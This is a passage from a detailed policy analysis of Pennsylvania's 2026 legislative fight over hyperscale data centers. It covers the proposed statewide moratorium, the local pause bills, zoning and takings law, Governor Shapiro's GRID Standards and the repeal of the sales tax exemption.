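The state had good reason to doubt that all the proposed projects were serious. Later in 2026, Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Data Centers* counted six projects under construction, ten with at least one state permit, and about 100 speculative ones. Some of these came from real estate developers who wanted building approval without naming their clients.

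Most of those would probably never be built, so they would not become empty buildings. Townships would still have to pay for hearings on them, and they could raise capacity prices if PJM included them in its forecasts. A campus that opened and later closed would cause the damage Murphy described and could leave other customers paying for its grid connection. Muth had raised the risk to other customers in a 2025 comment to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, writing that the existing model "socializes risk and privatizes reward".

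The deposits and exit fees in House Bill 1834 and the commission's model tariff are the best answer to the financial part of this argument. They can discourage speculative projects without stopping the others, because a developer with no client would struggle to put up $60 million, while one with a contract from Amazon could do so easily. The deposits and fees would not cover the demolition of an abandoned data center or the restoration of farmland, so a township would need a separate guarantee for that.

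### Fighting township by township

Residents who wanted to stop a data center usually had to organize from nothing. Concerned Citizens of Montour County began in August 2025 with four members and four days later held a town hall that drew about 120 people. It gathered about 3,000 signatures, roughly twice the population of the township where the rezoning was proposed. The county commissioners rejected the rezoning in February 2026, but Sam Burleigh, a co-founder of the group, told Inside Climate News that he expected more fights. A developer could come back with a site already zoned for industry, where opponents would have a weaker case.

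Other places faced several projects at once. At the May town hall, John Zola of Sugarloaf, in Luzerne County, described two major proposals nearby and eight more within 20 miles. Muth said local governments were spending heavily on experts to analyze applications. Murphy called the amount of local legislation "mind-boggling" and said a moratorium would give communities time to think.

AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that a city or county that pauses development may push it into a neighboring area with weaker protections. A statewide halt would avoid this within Pennsylvania, but projects could move out of state, and one that went to Ohio would still raise Pennsylvania's capacity prices.

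A statewide halt would also overrule any township that wanted a data center. Mark Ryman, a member of a citizens' group in Mifflinville, told Inside Climate News that people there were not necessarily against data centers but wanted developers to listen to them. Local officials were considering a new zoning ordinance to prepare for an application. Donahue's model ordinance was meant to make such preparation cheaper. It would have helped much less in a place like Archbald, which already had six proposals.

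### What the computing is for

Immigration advocates objected to some uses of data centers. Palantir, a software company, has built an AI platform that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations. In March 2026, Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia introduced a ready-made design meant to speed up data center construction, PhillyVoice reported. Murphy said that companies like Palantir were driving a "gold rush" and wanted everyone to believe they had to join it.

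The House bills did least to address this argument. None of them dealt with what a data center's customers could do with its computers. A company could pay for its own substation, report its water use and follow the model ordinance while running software that Murphy's members feared.

But a construction halt is a poor tool for this purpose. PhillyVoice did not connect Palantir to any particular project in Pennsylvania, and the federal government could use computers in another state. The halt would also stop new data centers that served hospitals or banks. Limits on government surveillance would address the concern more directly, though Pennsylvania's legislature could not set them for a federal agency. The argument works better as a reason to doubt the industry's urgency, since the state has less need to hurry if part of the demand comes from uses that people don't want.

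Residents also distrusted their own government. Colby Wesner of the Montour County group obtained state records about the proposal there. At a rally in June, he said they showed "how incredibly cozy our governor and his administration are with Amazon" (NewtownPANow, 2026). Close contact between the state and a company planning to spend $20 billion helps explain why many opponents did not trust officials to write the rules, though it does not prove wrongdoing.

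### Donahue's warning about fracking

Donahue's comparison with fracking, in which he told PhillyVoice that "in the end, we lost," implies that people who ask only for a halt can end up with neither a halt nor limits.

Burleigh took a different lesson from the state's history. Loggers stripped the hills, he said, and then came coal mines and fracking. People now say of each earlier industry, "yes, they gave us jobs, but now look at the mess we have". Inside Climate News' *Echoes of the Past in Pennsylvania Coal Towns' Fight Against Data Centers* reports that other rural residents also urged lawmakers not to repeat old mistakes. In this view, one of those mistakes was to regulate drilling and mining after they had begun.

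The two campaigns differ in ways that weaken Donahue's comparison. Gas companies had to drill where the gas was, while a data center company has many possible sites and may give up on one where it meets opposition. Opposition to data centers also seems to be broader. Feridun, an activist for 19 years who had worked on fracking, said she had never seen a response "where everybody is opposed". Muth's proposed pause also had an end date, and legislators could still pass limits during it.

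Muth expected public pressure for a moratorium to help even if the demand failed. She told Grid it would at least "drive real protections". The events of 2026 do not show that the demand hindered the House bills. Those bills stalled because Joe Pittman, the Senate's Republican leader, did not want to take up data center bills one at a time.

Donahue's warning still applies after a halt. If legislators passed one but failed to agree on any rules, construction would resume in 2029 under the laws of 2026. PennFuture's proposal avoids this because its moratorium would last until the rules existed. That makes it safer for data center opponents, but people who fear a permanent ban would be harder to persuade.

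### Jobs, taxes and neighboring states

The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania expected Amazon's $20 billion investment to create 1,250 high-tech jobs, or one for every $16 million. In discussing the $90 billion of investments that companies have announced, Penn State Extension cites an estimate that data centers could create more than 50,000 jobs across the state. At Amazon's ratio, $90 billion would support only about 5,600 long-term jobs, so most of the 50,000 would presumably be in construction or at other businesses.

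A three-year halt would most directly hurt construction workers, who depend on these jobs. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that national building trades unions worked against a statewide moratorium in Maine, which the governor vetoed. They also fought proposed rules in Illinois that would have made data centers supply their own energy. But in Pennsylvania, the head of the state's building trades unions supported House Bill 1834. A legislator who wanted both union support and protection for ratepayers therefore had a strong reason to prefer rules to a halt.

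Pittman's main concern was competition. He told Huangpu he wanted Pennsylvania to compete with neighboring states and attract "responsible development". A three-year halt would send companies a much clearer signal to leave than a reporting requirement would, and some might not return afterward.

However, neighboring states were also becoming stricter. New York's pause partly closed one large competitor for a year. In July New Jersey created a separate class of ratepayers for very large users, and it now lets data centers reduce their capacity obligations by paying for energy efficiency and storage for other customers, according to McGuireWoods (2026). Pennsylvania could adopt similar rules without being alone in the region, but a full halt would be much stricter than New Jersey's approach.

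The industry's warnings do not help much in choosing between rules and a halt. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Huangpu that the House bills alone could create enough uncertainty to prevent any future data center development in Pennsylvania. If that were true, rules would eliminate as many jobs as a moratorium. He was more likely overstating their effect, since developers were still proposing projects in states that had adopted rules.

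### The division among opponents

Groups worried about data centers agreed on most of the harms but wanted different things from the legislature. Some would accept data centers under strict rules, while the Delaware Riverkeeper Network later promoted a rally at the capitol under the slogan "No Data Centers".

| What they wanted | Group | View of the House bills |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania | Lobbied for the cost bill |
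| A pause until rules exist | PennFuture | Supported the cost, reporting and model ordinance bills |
| A three-year halt | Food & Water Watch's *PA Reps Float Weak Data Center Bill* (2026) | Neutral or opposed |
| No data centers | Delaware Riverkeeper Network | Opposed the model ordinance bill |

Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania assumed that some data centers would come whatever it did. Katie Blume, its legislative director, told Huangpu that communities should be "armed to protect themselves with the right tools". On 4 May, 12 days after the march, the group joined PennFuture and several lawmakers at the capitol to lobby for environmental bills, including House Bill 1834, according to PA Environment Daily (2026).

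PennFuture was therefore asking for both a moratorium and the House bills. In *Data Center 2026 Legislative Debrief*, Regan judged each bill by the group's four conditions for ending a moratorium. She had some doubts about letting an administration that favored data centers draft a model ordinance, and PennFuture had asked for public participation in the drafting. But she thought many of the bill's opponents mistakenly believed the ordinance would be mandatory.

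Food & Water Watch wanted the state to decide whether to have hyperscale data centers at all before it discussed conditions. Its organizer Ginny Marcille-Kerslake put the question as "if — not how" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. lawmakers must pass a full moratorium on hyperscale data centers*. She also wrote that Pennsylvanians had paid $492 million in 2024 for grid upgrades for 16 data centers. That figure supports a ban on passing such costs to other customers at least as well as it supports a halt. In April, the group dismissed a proposal for optional 180-day local pauses as "half-baked".

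Muth was closer to Food & Water Watch than to her fellow Democrats in the House. She told Grid that House Bill 1834 was "more performative than impactful", though she thought its ratepayer protections were "okay". She objected mainly that data centers could still get about 90 percent of their power from fossil fuels, a limit the bill would have tightened after 2027. At the May town hall she called Donahue's model ordinance a "crappy bill", and Wesner called it "a data center developer's dream".

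Support for the moratorium crossed party lines. Rosemary Brown, a Republican senator from northeastern Pennsylvania, had sat on the panel at a largely industry-friendly hearing in 2025. After nearly a dozen data center proposals appeared in her district, she signed on to Muth's moratorium and planned her own "Residents First" bills to regulate the industry, The Keystone reported.

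## The moratorium bill and the proposals for local pauses, May to July 2026

The Senate's Local Government Committee received Katie Muth's moratorium bill, Senate Bill 1359, on 4 June 2026 but took up two milder bills instead. One would let municipalities pause data center applications for up to 180 days, the other for up to 18 months. Both cleared the committee on 30 June, but the full Senate had not voted on either when legislators left for the summer.

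### What the moratorium bill would stop

Muth's three-page bill, the *Statewide Hyperscale Data Center Moratorium Act* (Pennsylvania General Assembly, 2026), would ban building or expanding hyperscale data centers in Pennsylvania for 36 months, as well as expanding a smaller data center enough to make it hyperscale. The ban would also cover new power plants and transmission equipment that a hyperscale data center needs. State agencies and local governments could not accept applications or issue permits for these projects during that time. Any approval they gave would be void, and the state's attorney general could sue to enforce the ban.

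The bill defines "hyperscale" much more broadly than the usual 100 MW threshold. It sets the threshold at 20 MW of monthly peak demand where the local electric utility has a peak load of at least 2,500 MW, and at 1 MW where the utility is smaller. The lower threshold makes sense for a very small utility, since 1 MW is 1 percent of a 100 MW peak, but it would also apply to a utility just under the 2,500 MW line, where 1 MW is 0.04 percent of the peak. Where the 1 MW threshold applies, the moratorium would stop data centers that serve a single company or hospital system.

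To measure a project, officials would add the load of all facilities at one location to the load of the customer's affiliated companies, so a developer could not escape the moratorium by dividing a campus among several small companies. But the rule on affiliates has no geographic limit. Read literally, it would count a company's four 6 MW data centers in different counties as 24 MW, and the company could not expand any of them.

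The halt on power plants would block the gas plants that developers want to build beside many of the new campuses. Muth had criticized the House's cost bill for allowing so much fossil fuel, and her own bill would address that directly. The effect on a plant that served both a campus and the public grid is less clear. If agencies refused permits for such plants, the moratorium would hold back new supply in a region already short of electricity.

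### Projects already under way

The moratorium would bar agencies from acting on pending applications as well as new ones, "regardless of when" they received them. The developers with proposals before Archbald's council would have to wait until 2029.

The bill would not revoke existing permits, but it has no exception for partly approved projects. A large campus needs many permits over several years, and the ban includes approvals for "commencement of operation", so a developer could finish a building and be unable to get permission to open it. The bill also halts "development", which could stop construction even where a developer has its permits. Courts would probably have to decide. Amazon's Salem Township campus, already under construction, might be affected if it still needed any approvals.

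One clause also makes it unclear whether the bill covers only hyperscale data centers. It bars permits for "a data center", without the word "hyperscale", so taken alone it would cover even the smallest. The bill's title and other provisions suggest that the omission was a drafting error, which legislators could easily correct.

Muth wanted local governments to use the moratorium for study and new zoning, but her bill would not require it. The bill assigns no study to any agency, sets no deadline for a report and provides no money. Supporters who expected the halt to force officials to do proper research were relying on political pressure.

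### The bill's supporters and the rally of 23 June

The printed bill lists two cosponsors: Carolyn Comitta, a Democrat from Chester County, and Rosemary Brown, the Republican from northeastern Pennsylvania. The Times News' *Bipartisan desire to tap brakes on data centers* also named Elder Vogel, a Republican from Beaver County, but the printed bill does not list him.

Brown told the newspaper that "too many questions" about the projects remained unanswered. Under her own bills, developers would have to show, before applying, that utilities could serve the completed project. The bills would also require a water study at least 30 days before an application and limit large data centers to industrial zones. Stacy Garrity, the Republican nominee for governor, said a full moratorium was unnecessary and preferred a shorter pause to let municipalities update their ordinances.

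Muth told Grid that having her name on the bill made its chances "decrease dramatically". Labor was another obstacle. Rob Bair, president of the Pennsylvania State Building and Construction Trades Council, supported the House bill on data center costs but told Spotlight PA (2026) that a moratorium might feel good in the short term and do harm for years afterward.

On 23 June Food & Water Watch held a rally for the bill in the capitol rotunda. Its press release, *180+ Impacted Residents Rally For Data Center Moratorium in Harrisburg, PA* (2026), gives attendance as more than 180 in the headline and "hundreds" in the text. WPXI's *Western Pennsylvanians head to Harrisburg to support data center moratorium legislation* (2026) reported that the group had expected hundreds and had arranged buses from three regions, including one that picked up over a dozen people in Monroeville. The Altoona Mirror's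 *Residents call for Pa. data center moratorium* described a "large throng" but gave no number. The figure of 180 is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and the organizers had no reason to underestimate their own crowd. It would make the rally slightly larger than the April march was expected to be.

Muth spoke, and Brown and Jamie Walsh, a Republican representative from Luzerne County, also attended. Several speakers accused Governor Shapiro of siding with technology companies. Colby Wesner, the Montour County campaigner, called the governor's GRID conditions for data centers a "PR stunt". Megan McDonough, Food & Water Watch's state director, said that developers had hunted communities instead of consulting them.

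McDonough told WPXI that the crowd's message was "no data centers in Pennsylvania". That went further than Muth's bill, which would let construction resume after three years. The message may have rallied supporters, but it also gave legislators reason to suspect that some campaigners saw the pause as a step toward a permanent ban.

### House Bill 2496: up to 180 days

The day after the rally, the House voted 201–1 for a much milder bill. Sponsored by Paul Friel, a Democrat from Chester County, it would give municipalities up to 180 days to write rules before considering data center applications. Eric Nelson, a Republican from Westmoreland County, cast the only vote against it, according to Hall (2026), in *Pa. House passes data center 'pause' along with Shapiro's plan*. Republicans who had opposed the House's cost bill as a burden on investment could support Friel's, which left the decision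 to local officials and did not add to a data center's running costs.

According to MeriTalk SLG, a municipality's governing body would adopt the pause by resolution at a public meeting. The pause would take effect retroactively from the public notice of that meeting. Any application submitted during the pause would count as received the day after the pause ended, and the new rules would apply to it.

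Suppose a township with no data center rules learns that a developer is about to apply. On 8 September it gives notice of a meeting on 15 September to consider a pause. The developer files on 10 September, hoping the old zoning will apply, and the township adopts the pause at the meeting. Because the pause dates from 8 September, the application is too late. If the township counts 180 days from the notice, it has until early March to adopt limits on noise and water use and a minimum distance from homes, and the developer must meet them.

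A developer who learned of the township's plans before the public notice could still file first. But the bill would make that harder, because officials could give notice before drafting any new rules.

On 30 June the Pennsylvania Senate Local Government Committee amended the bill and then approved it unanimously. According to the committee's *Meeting to consider SB 1345 and HB 2496* (2026), the changes limited the pause to new land development applications and clarified when a municipality could adopt another pause after the first expired.

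Because the bill applied only to new applications, it was fairer to developers who had already spent money under the existing rules, but much less useful in the places with the most proposals. Kyle Mullins, the sponsor of the House's energy and water reporting bill, told the House that one borough in Lackawanna County faced 16 data center applications. A pause could keep further applications there from getting in under the old rules, but would not delay those 16.

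### Senate Bill 1345: up to 18 months

Jarrett Coleman, a Republican senator from Lehigh County, proposed a longer local pause. His bill would let a municipality stop accepting, considering and approving new applications for "high-impact" data centers for up to 18 months. Coleman said the municipality would need a specific reason, such as writing an ordinance or analyzing power and water supplies (Downard, 2026, *Pa. legislature wrestles with how to handle data center developments*). It would also have to impose the pause by ordinance instead of by resolution, which generally takes longer and could give developers more time to file before it takes effect.

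In May, Sen. Jarrett Coleman and Walsh, the sponsor of a matching House bill, had described a broader measure. *Coleman, Walsh Seek to Combat Data Center Spread* (2026), from Coleman's office, said municipalities could pause both "unapproved and new" applications. The version before the Senate committee covered only new ones.

At the 30 June meeting, Brown tried to replace the text of Coleman's bill with Muth's three-year moratorium. The committee rejected her amendment 9–2, the closest Muth's proposal came to a vote that summer. Patty Kim, a Democrat, thought three years was too long. Dawn Keefer, the committee's Republican chair, argued that the state would be unconstitutionally "usurping those local powers", according to the Altoona Mirror's *Data center moratoriums backed in GOP-run Senate* (2026). The committee then approved Coleman's original bill 10–1. Brown voted for it, though her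 office's *Senate Committee Votes on Brown's Statewide Data Center Moratorium Amendment* says her constituents were not asking for "optional measures".

On July 11, the Senate Rules Committee approved Coleman's bill 13–4 (Broadband Breakfast, *Pennsylvania Senate Advances Bill Allowing 18-Month Data Center Moratoriums*, 2026). The bill advanced again the next day but did not get a floor vote before the summer recess (Swift, *State keeps tabs on data centers*, 2026). Friel's bill did not get one either. Even if the Senate had passed it, the House would have had to approve the committee's changes.

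Joe Pittman, the Senate majority leader, remained open to the idea, and his office said in a later statement that he would consider letting local governments make "moratorium decisions". The statement encouraged supporters of the two local bills but offered nothing to Muth.

| | Senate Bill 1359 (Muth) | House Bill 2496 (Friel) | Senate Bill 1345 (Coleman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The legislature, for the whole state | Each municipality, by resolution | Each municipality, by ordinance |
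| Length | 36 months | Up to 180 days | Up to 18 months |
| Scope | Data centers of 20 MW or more (1 MW in smaller utilities' areas) and the power plants and lines they need; includes pending applications | New data center applications | New applications for "high-impact" data centers |
| Conditions | None; no study required | Public meeting and notice; limits on repeating the pause | A specific reason, such as writing new rules or studying water supply |
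| Furthest stage by July 2026 | In Senate committee; the panel rejected its text as an amendment, 9–2 | Passed the House 201–1 and a Senate committee unanimously | Cleared two Senate committees, 10–1 and 13–4 |

On 30 June the House also voted 171–31 for Joe Ciresi's bill to stop local officials from signing nondisclosure agreements with developers. Walsh said that such an agreement had "ripped a community apart" in his district because elected leaders could not be honest with residents. Josh Kail, a Republican from Beaver County, replied that companies need confidentiality while they investigate a site and that nobody forces a local official to sign. He thought the bill would take away the kind of local choice that the House had just supported in Friel's bill.

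### What municipalities can do without a new law

Many American communities have paused data centers without special permission from their states. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* counts at least 100 local moratoriums nationwide. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota have laws that expressly allow local governments to impose moratoriums, and officials in New York and Louisiana can rely on their general power to protect public health and safety. Pennsylvania's courts have refused to find such a power in state law.

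The leading case began in Hellam Township, York County. In July 1995 the township stopped most new residential subdivisions for a year while it revised its plans, and later extended the halt by two months. Three landowners submitted plans in August 1996, about two weeks before the revised rules took effect, and the township rejected them. Two lower courts sided with the township, reasoning that the power to zone implied the power to pause development.

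The state Supreme Court reversed those decisions in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (Zappala, 2001). It found no such implied power in the Municipalities Planning Code, which lets municipalities write zoning rules but does not mention a general power to suspend them. Hellam Township had spent more than a year trying to keep projects from going ahead under its old rules. The court ordered it to review the landowners' plans under the ordinances in effect when they filed.

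A Pennsylvania township that voted today to stop considering data centers would face the same problem. It has two narrower tools. The municipal curative amendment gives officials up to 180 days to fix zoning they have declared invalid. They can also sometimes rely on the "pending ordinance doctrine". In a 1971 case, a borough could refuse a permit for a gas station because it had already published a proposed zoning change that would prohibit one there.

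The doctrine is much less useful against a data center campus, because a campus usually needs approval of a land development plan, and Zappala confirmed that the doctrine does not apply when a developer submits one. The National Law Review's *Commonwealth Court Restricts the Pending Ordinance Doctrine* describes a later dispute over a proposed warehouse in Greene Township, Franklin County, in which the court also sided with the developers.

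Friel's and Coleman's bills would give municipalities the power to adopt a pause, which Hellam Township lacked. The rule against exclusionary zoning would still apply when a pause ended, so a township could not use the pause to write a ban. A municipality that kept renewing its pause would also invite an exclusionary zoning claim, so the Senate committee was right to clarify when officials could adopt another.

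### Why the legislature can do more

Zappala's opinion also explains why a moratorium passed by the legislature would be legally stronger. The court refused to create a power to halt development but said the legislature could authorize one "with proper safeguards". It quoted a 1949 decision that addressed the argument that landowners will rush to file before new rules take effect. The earlier court found some merit in the argument but told cities to take it to the legislature, and it saw little sign that such rushes caused serious trouble. Supporters of Friel's bill were now bringing legislators evidence of such trouble.

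Keefer's constitutional objection to a statewide halt is hard to reconcile with the opinion, which calls the legislature's authority over municipal powers "supreme". If legislators can give townships the power to approve data centers, they can suspend that power for three years. Her preference for local choice is a better argument as a matter of policy.

A statewide halt would also change the dispute over exclusionary zoning. A developer could hardly accuse one township of excluding data centers when state law barred every township from approving them, but it could still challenge the state law as an unreasonable limit on property use. In the 1971 gas station case, the court warned that a municipality could not constitutionally declare "time out" and stop all development. Muth's bill is easier to defend because it covers one industry and has an end date, but the warning suggests that legislators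 cannot ignore landowners' rights entirely.

### Property-rights claims

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Strict limits on how owners use their land can count as a taking even if they keep the title. In a 2002 case about development around Lake Tahoe, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking. Courts must weigh the owner's economic loss, what the owner expected when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

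The moratoriums in that case lasted 32 months in total, four fewer than Muth's would. That is encouraging for her bill, although the court suggested that judges might be more skeptical of moratoriums longer than a year.

The result of a takings claim would depend on the project. Suppose a developer has an option to buy a farm and has applied to build a campus there. After a three-year halt, the land would still be worth at least its value as a farm, so the developer would probably struggle to prove a taking. Now suppose another developer has spent $1 billion on a building and needs only a final permit to open it. At 6 percent interest, a three-year delay would cost that developer $180 million, before counting lost income. This developer's claim would be far stronger, and it could arise under Muth's bill because the bill covers approvals to begin operating.

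To reduce the risk, Columbia Law School recommends keeping a moratorium short, applying it only to future applications and allowing exceptions for hardship. Muth's bill does none of these. Governments also usually need to show that a pause will give them time to study a problem or finish new rules, which is harder when the law does not require a study. Friel's amended bill is short and covers only new applications. Coleman's also covers only new applications and requires a reason, but its 18 months is longer than the one year many state laws allow.

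New York's one-year pause is shorter and narrower than the moratorium in Muth's bill. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) explains that the pause covers only incomplete permit applications, so a developer that had already submitted a complete application could continue. Muth could add similar exceptions and still halt other projects for three years, but some of the campuses that residents most wanted to stop might then go ahead.

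### Hill County, Texas

Kim raised the legal risks at the 30 June committee meeting by pointing to rural Hill County, Texas. In May its commissioners had voted 3–2 to stop new data centers in unincorporated areas for up to a year. A developer, RCM Hill, sued on 27 May for $100 million. The company had contracts for more than 800 acres. *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (KERA News, 2026) reports that it had spent over 16 months and nearly $1 million on the project.

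The moratorium lasted only a few weeks. On 4 June the county commissioners voted unanimously to end it and require developers to complete a checklist instead, as Goldenstein (2026) reported. The developer later dropped the suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 in public funds for the developer's attorneys, according to KXXV. That was one-thousandth of the original demand.

The company argued in its suit that the moratorium had taken its property and interfered with its contracts, and that the county had no authority to impose it. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) called the argument about authority perhaps the developers' strongest. Texas counties, unlike the state's cities, have no general zoning power. Robert Paterson, a professor at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the state had always treated counties as "rural toddlers".

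No court ruled on either argument, so the case offers little evidence on whether a three-year moratorium would be a taking. It is more useful as a warning to Pennsylvania townships that want to act without the state's permission, because they, like Hill County, would lack the authority to impose a general halt. Friel's and Coleman's bills would give them that authority, so Kim's example supports passing one of the bills at least as much as it supports caution.

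State permission would protect a township from the claim that it had exceeded its powers, but a developer could still seek compensation or challenge the new zoning. Municipalities could therefore still face lawsuits, despite Walsh's promise that they could act "without fear of litigation". A small township might settle even a weak case to avoid the legal costs, as Hill County did. Under a statewide moratorium, developers would have more reason to sue the state, which can better afford a long case.

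Hill County's judge, Shane Brassell, still considered the moratorium a partial success. He said some of the less desirable developers had left and the county had learned of projects it hadn't known about. The checklist may also deter projects without banning them. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) told developers to expect more local governments to demand detailed information about traffic, infrastructure and water. Pennsylvania municipalities can already ask for much of this information when their zoning makes data centers a conditional use.

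### Would an optional pause add anything?

Food & Water Watch thought Friel's bill was almost worthless. When he announced it in April, the group said municipalities already had the right to a 180-day pause. In the group's *PA Senate Committee to Hear Weak Data Center Bill* (2026), Ginny Marcille-Kerslake called the bill a "performative baby-step" that was holding up Muth's bill. The group had already helped four municipalities adopt six-month pauses through curative amendments: West Whiteland in Chester County, and Butler Township, West Hazleton and Hazle Township in Luzerne County.

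Those four pauses show that the existing tool can work. Friel replied that it has too many restrictions. Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Pa. House passes Friel bill to create 'pause button'* notes that officials must declare their zoning invalid, must act before a developer files, and can use the tool only once every three years. Declaring a zoning ordinance invalid is also uncomfortable when a developer may be looking for grounds to sue.

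Brown's office took a position between the two, calling the bill a modest expansion of the existing process. This seems about right for municipalities with zoning. The bill may change more for those without it, since they have no ordinance to declare invalid and so can't use the existing process. Friel said that many rural municipalities have no zoning, and even Food & Water Watch's objection in June referred only to "communities with zoning".

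The group's more important complaint was that the pause would be optional and short. Residents who did not trust their local officials would still depend on them to adopt it. Six months is little time for a small township to hire experts, study its water supply and write an ordinance that can survive a lawsuit. Coleman's bill would largely solve the problem of time by allowing 18 months, but it would still leave the choice to local officials and exempt applications they had already received. Either bill would have left the existing proposals in Archbald in place.

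## The budget deal of July 2026 and the reporting duty that became law

In May 2026, after the House had sent the Senate four data center bills, Joe Pittman, the Republican majority leader, told Huangpu he didn't "think we should be looking at individual bills right now". He said he appreciated the House's work but wanted to consider the subject "holistically" and keep Pennsylvania competitive with its neighbors.

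A single package was a reasonable idea because it could have made the House bills consistent. They used different thresholds (25 MW for the cost rules, 10 MW for yearly reports and 100,000 gallons of water a day for notice before construction) and divided the work among the PUC, DEP and a legislative commission. But in May the full Senate had not voted on any data center bill, including those by its own members, so waiting for a package meant that no bill advanced. The annual budget, which the leaders of both chambers negotiate with the governor, became the first real chance for a deal.

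### The GRID Standards

Governor Shapiro wanted the budget deal to include his own plan. On 27 May he released the full GRID Standards, which he had outlined in February. They covered only developers that wanted the state's support. Those developers would apply for certification to the Department of Revenue and the Office of Transformation and Opportunity, which coordinates large projects. The standards had requirements in four areas: energy costs, openness with the community, jobs and the environment.

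The energy requirements were the most demanding. A developer would have to build, bring online or buy enough new generating capacity to meet its data center's demand, and pay the full cost. The capacity would generally have to come from the data center's "deliverability area", the part of the grid whose lines can carry power to it. A share rising to 32 percent in 2035 would have to come from reliable clean sources in Pennsylvania, as in the House's cost bill. The developer would also pay for any grid upgrade that its demand caused, even in part.

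House Bill 1834 could not address the higher prices that data centers cause in PJM's capacity auctions, but the demand for new capacity did. If a 300 MW campus brought 300 MW of new supply and its share of the reserve, the auction would be no tighter than before. But if the campus opened two years before its power plant, everyone in the region could pay higher prices in the meantime. A gas plant would also add to demand for natural gas.

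To meet the community requirements, a developer would have to hold public meetings and consult local officials early enough for them to influence the design. It would also have to name the data center's user and disclose the planned acreage, building size, peak demand, water use and source, and two measures of efficiency. Power usage effectiveness is a data center's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use, so a figure of 1.3 means cooling and other equipment add 30 percent. Water usage effectiveness compares water use with the computers' electricity use. Residents would get this information before construction, whereas Kyle Mullins's reporting bill applied only after a data center opened.

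The environmental requirements included batteries for backup power where possible, or generators that meet strict emissions limits. Developers near the state's cleanest streams would have to support extra monitoring.

The job and investment requirements were higher than those for the existing sales tax exemption:

| | Existing exemption | GRID Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $75 million or $100 million, depending on the county | $250 million |
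| Permanent jobs by year four | 25 or 45, depending on the county | 50, each paying at least 125% of the state's average wage |
| Annual payroll after year four | $1 million | $1.5 million |

Developers would also have to create 200 construction jobs at prevailing wages. A company planning a multibillion-dollar campus could easily meet all of these requirements. The $1.5 million payroll rule is especially weak, since the state's own example of a typical data center has 50 workers earning about $78,000 each, and 20 of them would be enough to meet it.

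In return, certified projects would get faster permits and tax relief. Shapiro could speed up permits on his own, through the PA Permit Fast Track program, but only the legislature could change the terms of the sales tax exemption, which it had set in 2021. Until it did, a developer could ignore GRID and still buy servers tax-free.

### House Bill 2650

House Bill 2650 would have closed that gap by limiting the tax break to GRID-certified projects. The House passed it on 24 June, the same day it passed the bill for 180-day local pauses. Certified projects would have to show every year that they still complied, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Legislation to Codify Governor Shapiro's GRID Standards into Law Passes House*. Under the standards, the Department of Revenue could revoke a project's certification and recover some or all of its tax savings.

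Liz Hanbidge, a Democratic representative, wrote in a newsletter for Pennsylvania House Democrats that GRID should set minimum protections without ruling out stronger ones. She quoted a colleague who said the bill would attach conditions to the tax break for the first time, though the exemption already required investment and jobs. The new conditions would concern power, openness and the environment.

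The bill would have relied on a financial incentive. Suppose a company plans to buy $3 billion of eligible equipment. At the 6 percent sales tax rate, certification would save it $180 million at the start, and another $90 million whenever it replaced half the equipment. The company would probably apply if meeting the standards cost less than that, but if it cost more, the company could pay the tax and build anyway, provided it had its permits and local approvals. House Bill 1834, by contrast, required data centers to pay their grid costs.

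Shapiro's May announcement also included a condition that could have weakened the incentive. GRID applicants would have to spend their tax savings on public priorities such as education and infrastructure. The announcement did not specify what share, but a company that had to spend all of its savings this way would have little financial reason to seek certification beyond faster permits.

Two Democratic senators, John Kane and Steve Santarsiero, planned a matching bill, and the head of the state's building trades unions supported Shapiro's approach. But the Senate never considered House Bill 2650, according to *$50.8 billion compromise budget in Pa. goes to Gov. Shapiro* (Downard, Hall and colleagues, 2026).

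### The fight over the sales tax exemption

Many legislators wanted to end the tax break altogether. It cost the state $41.1 million in the 2024–25 budget year and $114.8 million in 2025–26, and a state report projected that it would cost $517.2 million in 2030–31, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026). Hanbidge's newsletter gave much lower figures, about $80 million so far and another $235 million by 2030, which probably came from an older projection.

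By the end of June, legislators had four competing proposals:

| Bill | What would happen to the exemption | Progress by the end of June |
|---|---|---|
| House Bill 2198 | Repeal | Passed the House 197–5 on 25 June |
| House Bill 1667, as the Senate amended it | Repeal, as part of a larger tax bill | Passed the Senate 44–6 on 25 June |
| Senate Bill 1344 | Repeal, with tax revenue going to the state's highway fund | In the Senate Finance Committee |
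| House Bill 2650 | Only GRID-certified projects would get a tax break | Passed the House on 24 June |

In the House debate on repeal, Mullins described the six campuses proposed in Archbald and said, "Tell me that's appropriate." Four Republicans and one Democrat voted against repeal. Eric Nelson, one of the Republicans, had also cast the only vote against local pauses. The Democrat, Manuel Guzman of Berks County, said a developer had proposed a data center at a former power station in his district. He argued that the country was in a "cold war" over artificial intelligence and that Pennsylvania could be a leader.

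The House had voted a day earlier to keep the tax exemption for certified projects. A member could support both bills as improvements on the existing law, but the bills conflicted. If the state repealed the exemption, Shapiro could no longer use it to persuade developers to bring their own power.

The Senate's repeal came with other tax changes that the House would have had to accept or negotiate away. LegiScan's *PA HB1667* shows that the Senate took a bill the House passed in 2025 and added education tax credit provisions and a ban on taxing electricity sellers' gross receipts. WDAD's *STATE SENATE PASSES HOUSE BILL TO CUT TAXES ON ELECTRIC BILLS* (2026) also mentioned tax cuts on school supplies. The Senate's 44–6 vote is weaker evidence of support for repeal than the House's 197–5 vote, because some senators may have voted for the bill mainly to cut taxes. The bill went to the House Rules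 Committee on 26 June and stayed there.

Repeal failed because the House and Senate never passed the same text. Swift reported that the final budget package did not include a Tax Code bill, which could have carried a compromise. Shapiro preferred to attach conditions to the exemption. The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry argued that repeal would discourage investment, according to its *2026-27 State Budget Rundown* (2026).

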